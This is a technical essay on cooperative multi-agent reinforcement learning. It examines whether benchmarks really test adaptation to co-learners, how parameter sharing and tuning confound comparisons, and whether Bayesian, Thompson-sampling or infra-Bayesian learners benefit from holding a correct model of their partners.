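Two methods can score the same either because both handle the difficulty or because the task doesn't contain it. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) suspect the second explanation. They trained agents with independent PPO on a game in which four agents choose actions and predict one another's choices. Each agent observes only its two neighbours' previous actions, and the team's reward is the accuracy of the predictions. Some agents were "blind" and received no observations.

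| Agents | Score with the partners they trained with | Score with two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the others because the agents had settled on a convention, such as a fixed pattern of actions, that made everyone easy to predict. When Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four agents with partners that cycled through the actions from a random starting point, all the scores fell by about half or more. Some loss was unavoidable, since no agent can know in advance where a cycle starts. But the algorithm could learn to predict partners when the task required it. When new agents trained with the cycling partners from the beginning, those with memory learned to identify the cycles, while the blind ones failed to.

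Once co-learners settle on a convention, they stop changing, so each agent's environment becomes nearly stationary. The agents still have to reach the convention while everyone is learning, so success shows that independent PPO can do this, but not that the agents can adapt to partners who behave differently.

Tessera and colleagues then ran the same checks on three established benchmarks. They measured mutual information, here meaning how much an agent's observation or memory reveals about its next action.

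| Benchmark | Agents | Training steps | Does memory help? | Do agents rely on observations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | 2 | 10 billion | No | Yes, at 69% of the possible maximum |
| MABrax (simulated robots with divided control) | 2 to 6 | 10 million | No, agents without memory did better | On some robots, blind agents still earned a fair return |
| SMAX (a fast version of StarCraft) | 5 | 10 million | Yes, by a large margin | Moderately, at 22% |

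The SMAX test used the rules of SMAC-v2, a 2023 revision with random starting positions and more hidden information. SMAC-v2's designers had found that agents could win many of the original StarCraft maps using only the time step, not their observations. If a fixed sequence of actions can win a battle, a tie between two critics on that map is weak evidence about which is better at handling partners' hidden information or changing behaviour. The newer maps are a better test, though Tessera and colleagues take the 22% figure as a sign that benchmarks could be much more demanding.

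### Parameter sharing and tuning

Parameter sharing makes these comparisons harder to interpret. When all agents train one network, ten agents supply it with ten times as much experience per step as one agent would. An agent's partners also change whenever it does, and in the same way. An algorithm can still count as independent because its critic receives no information about the other agents, even though a central program collects everyone's experience. If such an algorithm does well, that shows the agents didn't need a centralized critic, but not that they could have learned separately, as robots belonging to different companies would have to.

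Sharing a network between agents can also hurt. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. If they share a network and receive the same input, both play A with the same probability p, so their choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. With separate networks, they can earn 1 every time. Developers usually fix this by adding each agent's index to the input, so one network can learn several roles. A study that compares a shared decentralized critic with separate centralized critics, or the reverse, may therefore be measuring the effect of sharing. Lyu and colleagues count the option of sharing as an advantage of decentralized critics, whose input also stays the same size as the team grows.

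Tuning can have a similar effect. Maisonhaute and colleagues argue that differing implementations and inconsistent baselines make multi-agent algorithms hard to compare. They describe BenchMARL, a 2024 tool for running different algorithms in the same environment, and built a framework that lets researchers swap one component at a time. A fair test of the critic would keep the algorithm, sharing and tuning effort the same and change only what the critic receives.

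Tessera and colleagues gave every agent its own network, so parameter sharing can't explain the conventions. But they tested only independent PPO and left parameter sharing and centralized critics such as MAPPO's for future work. The equal-gradient theorem suggests that, in their prediction game, a critic that receives all agents' actions and histories would push the agents towards the same conventions on average once its values were accurate. The agents would then probably do just as badly with the cycling partners.

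## Whether a model that contained the co-learners would be enough

When Tessera and colleagues trained new agents with cycling partners from the start, the agents with memory learned to identify the cycles. In Bayesian terms, their hypothesis class now included partners that cycle. This suggests that independent learners fail simply because their beliefs lack a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues come close to this diagnosis when they attribute the poor results of model-free learning, especially in social dilemmas, to the invalid stationarity assumption.

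The diagnosis is right only if a learner stops failing when its model includes its co-learners and keeps failing otherwise.

### A partner that alternates

The diagnosis works best when the partner follows a clear pattern. The earlier Bayesian learner assumes that its partner plays A with a fixed probability. If the partner in the matching game instead alternates between A and B, whatever the learner does, the learner soon settles on an estimate near 0.5.

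If the learner always plays the same action, it earns half of the possible reward. Acting on its estimate can be worse. After every odd-numbered round it has seen one more A than B, so it plays A just as the partner switches to B. After every even-numbered round its estimate is exactly 0.5, and if it then guesses at random, it averages 0.25 per round overall. Different initial beliefs about the fixed probability can't raise its average above 0.5, because seeing an A never lowers its estimate for A, so it won't switch to B right after seeing A.

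A second learner believes that the partner's next action depends on its last one, with a separate unknown probability for each case. The learner has to guess in the first three rounds. By then it has seen B follow A once and A follow B once, so it predicts correctly from the fourth round on. Its expected reward over 100 rounds is 98.5.

A learner can also consider both hypotheses. Even if it gives one-step memory a prior probability of one in a thousand, memory becomes the more probable hypothesis after 16 rounds. Q-learning benefits similarly if the learner's state includes the partner's last action, because the environment is then a stationary MDP.

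The alternating partner doesn't learn, but the argument also covers a partner that does, provided that the learner's class contains the partner's algorithm. The argument fails if both agents are Bayesians of the second kind, because neither agent's class contains the other. Each agent's choices depend on everything it has seen, not just on its last action.

### Accurate forecasts and poor play

A grain of truth guarantees good forecasts of what follows the agent's actual actions, but not of what would happen if it acted differently. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how severe the resulting failures can be.

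A "dogmatic prior" can be constructed around any policy π that a program can carry out. The prior gives most of its weight to one hypothesis, called hell. Hell makes the same predictions as the rest of the prior as long as the agent follows π, but after the first departure from π it predicts a reward of 0 forever. An agent that follows π never sees any evidence against hell, so hell's weight never falls.

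Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and hell has ten times the weight of everything else combined. The agent then expects an average reward of at most 1/11, about 0.09, if it departs from π. It keeps following π as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

Leike and colleagues use this prior in matching pennies, where agent 1 wins when the actions match. Agent 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and agent 2 always plays heads. Agent 1 wins two rounds out of three, but it could win every round by always playing heads. Agent 2 could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. With suitable dogmatic priors, both agents still keep to their policies forever, even though both priors contain the true environment, including the other agent, and both agents forecast their own rewards correctly.

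Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes the players know the game, whereas in the example neither agent knows the rules or even that it has an opponent. If agent 2 knew it was playing matching pennies, it would never settle for winning a third of the rounds. Whatever probability it gave to agent 1 playing heads, it would expect one of its own two actions to win at least half the time.

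The dogmatic prior is contrived, but the problem is more general. If a single wrong action can cause a permanent loss, a Bayes-optimal agent may have good reason never to try an action it suspects is harmful, and so may never learn that the action was safe. Wyeth and colleagues see the belief that exploration is too dangerous as the main obstacle to proving convergence for Bayesian players in general games.

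### Exploring by Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis at random and acts on it for a while, solves part of this problem. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses an agent that keeps to each draw for one effective horizon, long enough to cover all but a fraction ε of the discounted future.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the effective horizon is 22 steps for ε = 0.1 and 44 steps for ε = 0.01. The algorithm lowers ε over time, so the agent commits to each draw for longer.

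With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in eleven is a hypothesis other than hell. If the best policy for that hypothesis departs from π, the agent departs too. A single reward above 0 after the departure refutes hell.

The theorem assumes a countable class of environments that includes the true one, a finite number of actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and discount weights with a finite sum. The environment can be nonstationary and partially observable. Under these assumptions, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value goes to zero. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and according to the paper, concrete rates are likely impossible for such large classes.

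The theorem measures this gap from wherever the agent has ended up. If the agent has fallen into a trap where every reward is 0, the gap is also 0, because no policy can do better from there. Regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best informed policy, includes the loss from falling into the trap. Leike points out in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that traps make it impossible to guarantee that regret grows more slowly than time. Thompson sampling has this guarantee only in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

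The result extends to several agents if their hypothesis class comes from a shared reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues show that if every agent uses Thompson sampling over this class, then for every ε > 0, each agent's policy is within ε of a best reply with probability approaching 1. This holds in every computable game, even if the agents don't know the rules. The agents still don't learn what would happen in situations they never reach.

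Wyeth and colleagues add two technical conditions. The class must contain the other agents' Thompson-sampling strategies, including their random exploration. The prior weights must add up to exactly 1, because an agent whose weights add up to less than 1 would sometimes fail to draw any environment. This rules out the usual priors that favour simple programs.

### Which failures a correct model removes

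A grain of truth is therefore not sufficient for good play when agents don't know the game. The table applies the diagnosis to the failures and successes of independent learners described so far:

| Behaviour | Effect of a correct model of the co-learners |
|---|---|
| Lag after a partner changes | Removed, because the learner can anticipate the change |
| Outdated replay data | Removed, because old data becomes evidence of how the partner learns |
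| Cycling in rock-paper-scissors | Removed if both agents have such a model and know the game |
| Staying at (b, b) in the climbing game | Removed only if the learner is very patient |
| Choosing between two equilibria | None, if the learner's beliefs fit both |
| Convergence of average policies in two-player zero-sum games | Not needed |
| Convergence of independent gradient learners in potential games | Not needed |

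In the climbing game, agents at (b, b) already predict each other correctly. Suppose the row player also knows how its partner learns, and that ten consecutive rounds of a would make the partner switch to a for good. The row player would have to accept −30 in each of those rounds to get 11 instead of 7 afterwards. This is worthwhile only if its discount factor is above about 0.99. At 0.9, a row player with a perfect model of its partner would stay at (b, b).

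The prisoner's dilemma players who only decide how long to cooperate have the same problem. They have a grain of truth, but their priors determine which equilibrium they reach.

The diagnosis is consistent with independent learners succeeding when their partners eventually settle down, because the environment is then stationary. This is a good explanation for potential games, where the agents climb the same function and can stop changing. It doesn't explain the zero-sum results, since the average policies can approach an equilibrium while the current policies keep cycling. Low-regret rules also don't use a model of the opponent.

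### Sequence models that infer their opponents

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) came closest to a practical test in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained small sequence models, which choose each action from the whole history of the episode, on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against randomly drawn fixed opponents, whose chance of cooperating depended only on the previous round. The alternating partner is a fixed opponent of this kind. The agents weren't told whether their opponent was learning or fixed.

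The agents learned to cooperate under both learning algorithms tested. One was an ordinary independent actor-critic method. The other trained a sequence model to predict actions, observations and rewards, used the model to simulate how each action would turn out, and made the better actions more likely.

Weis and colleagues explain this result by splitting the process into stages. Agents trained only against fixed opponents learned to find the best reply within an episode. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of such an agent learned to exploit this adaptation by steering the copy towards cooperation while taking the larger share of the reward. When two of these exploiters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

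Two variants led to mutual defection. In the first, the agents trained only with other learners. This supports the diagnosis, since these agents had no reason to learn to identify different opponents, although the variant also dropped the initial training on games between fixed opponents. In the second, the agents received the fixed opponents' exact probabilities and a label for other learners. This better information led to a worse outcome, so accurate knowledge of one's opponent doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium.

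The actor-critic agents also cooperated without a separate model that predicts their opponent. Their networks may still represent the opponent implicitly, since they take the whole history as input. The experiment covers only one game, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit would occur in other games.

### What a centralized critic supplies

A learner's environment combines the rules of the game with the strategies of the other agents. A centralized critic that takes every agent's actions as input can learn the rules, but it doesn't predict the other agents' next actions. With the alternating partner, an actor without memory gets only half the reward, however accurate its critic is. To follow the pattern, the actor needs as input either the partner's last action or its own last action and reward, from which it can infer the partner's last action.

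Some centralized methods also use the partners' current policies, as MADDPG does with its copied actors. These copies show how the partners would act now, but not how the partners' policies will change at their next updates. Adding the partners' learning rules would give the critic a fuller model, but after training the actor would still have to infer the partners' behaviour from its own observations.

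### Learners whose hypotheses are all wrong

No program can learn to predict every other program, so a practical learner has to expect that its class excludes the truth. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, take this as their starting point. Infra-Bayesianism separates uncertainty that an agent can express as probabilities from uncertainty for which it has no basis to assign any. In the second case, the agent keeps a set of possibilities without weights and chooses the policy with the best worst case:

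value of a policy = min over the set of ( λ · E[return] + b )

Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution over histories, a scale λ and an offset b. When an observation rules out some histories, the update adds to b the value they would have had. This keeps the agent's later choices consistent with the plan it made at the start.

In one experiment, Aryal and colleagues used two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change at every step through an unknown mechanism. The chance stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, and would not switch even if the first arm gave higher rewards for a long time. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would choose the same arm.

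In the matching game, an agent that follows the worst-case rule and puts no limits on its partner's behaviour would choose A and B with equal probability. It would earn 0.5 per round against any partner, including the alternating one. The rule protects the agent from being exploited, but to earn more, the agent needs specific hypotheses about its partner.

The main experiment used one arm that paid 1 with probability 0.7 and another that did so with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of a reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent gave no probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents did, and some of them had a badly wrong prior. Regret here is the expected loss compared with an agent that knows the world:

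| Agent | Share of risky worlds | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| Bayesian, correct prior | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 99% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| Thompson sampling, prior of 1% for risky | 99% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| Infra-Bayesian | 1% | 0% | 39.6 |
| Bayesian, correct prior | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. If so, a regret of 9.6 corresponds to a single pull of that arm. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm almost every time, so its regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's.

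Even the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior gave the risky world a 1% chance, so this experiment doesn't test a missing grain of truth. The agent failed because the damage was done before it had time to correct its prior. This fits the theory on traps, where a grain of truth with a small weight can help very little. The agents also faced no co-learners, and the problems had no states. Aryal and colleagues add that their agent's regret still grows linearly with time.

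### Limited memory and computation

A learner doesn't need an exact model to predict well. Suppose its class contains a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a million, whose log loss is 0.01 per round worse than the truth's. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's average extra log loss is at most 0.01 + 13.8 / 10,000, or about 0.011 per round. In the matching game, a learner with forecasts this good loses at most about 0.15 of reward per round, while the learner that assumes a fixed probability loses at least 0.5 per round against the alternating partner.

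Finding a hypothesis this close to the truth gets harder as the partner's memory gets longer. In a two-player game with two actions each, a table that predicts the partner from the last round needs four entries. It needs 1,024 for the last five rounds and about a million for the last ten. Sequence models avoid these tables by generalizing across similar histories, but they are not guaranteed to generalize correctly to a new kind of partner.

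Real agents also can't follow the regress of mutual prediction to its end because, as Wyeth and colleagues point out, their computing power is limited. If two agents each reason three levels deep and model the other as reasoning two levels deep, each is wrong about the other, and adding a level to both leaves the same error.

### An experiment that could separate the two readings

To test the diagnosis, researchers could keep the game, the amount of data and the exploration the same and vary only which partners a learner can represent. One version would assume that its partner's policy is fixed, another would assume that the partner has one-step memory, and a third would include the partner's actual learning algorithm, with unknown settings, in its model class. Researchers would record the learner's forecasting loss and its reward separately.

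The matching game, with its alternating and learning partners, would test whether better forecasts increase reward when drift is the main difficulty. In the climbing game, the pair would start at (b, b). If the diagnosis is right, the third learner should forecast better and escape (b, b). If the obstacle is the game itself, its forecasts should improve but its reward should stay at 7, at least with a discount factor of 0.9.

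A further run would have the third learner use Thompson sampling instead of purely Bayes-optimal choices in a game whose payoffs it doesn't know. Any gain in reward would come from exploration, because both learners would have the true partner in their class. Weis and colleagues' variants can't separate these effects, since one changed the training partners and the other changed what the agents knew about them.
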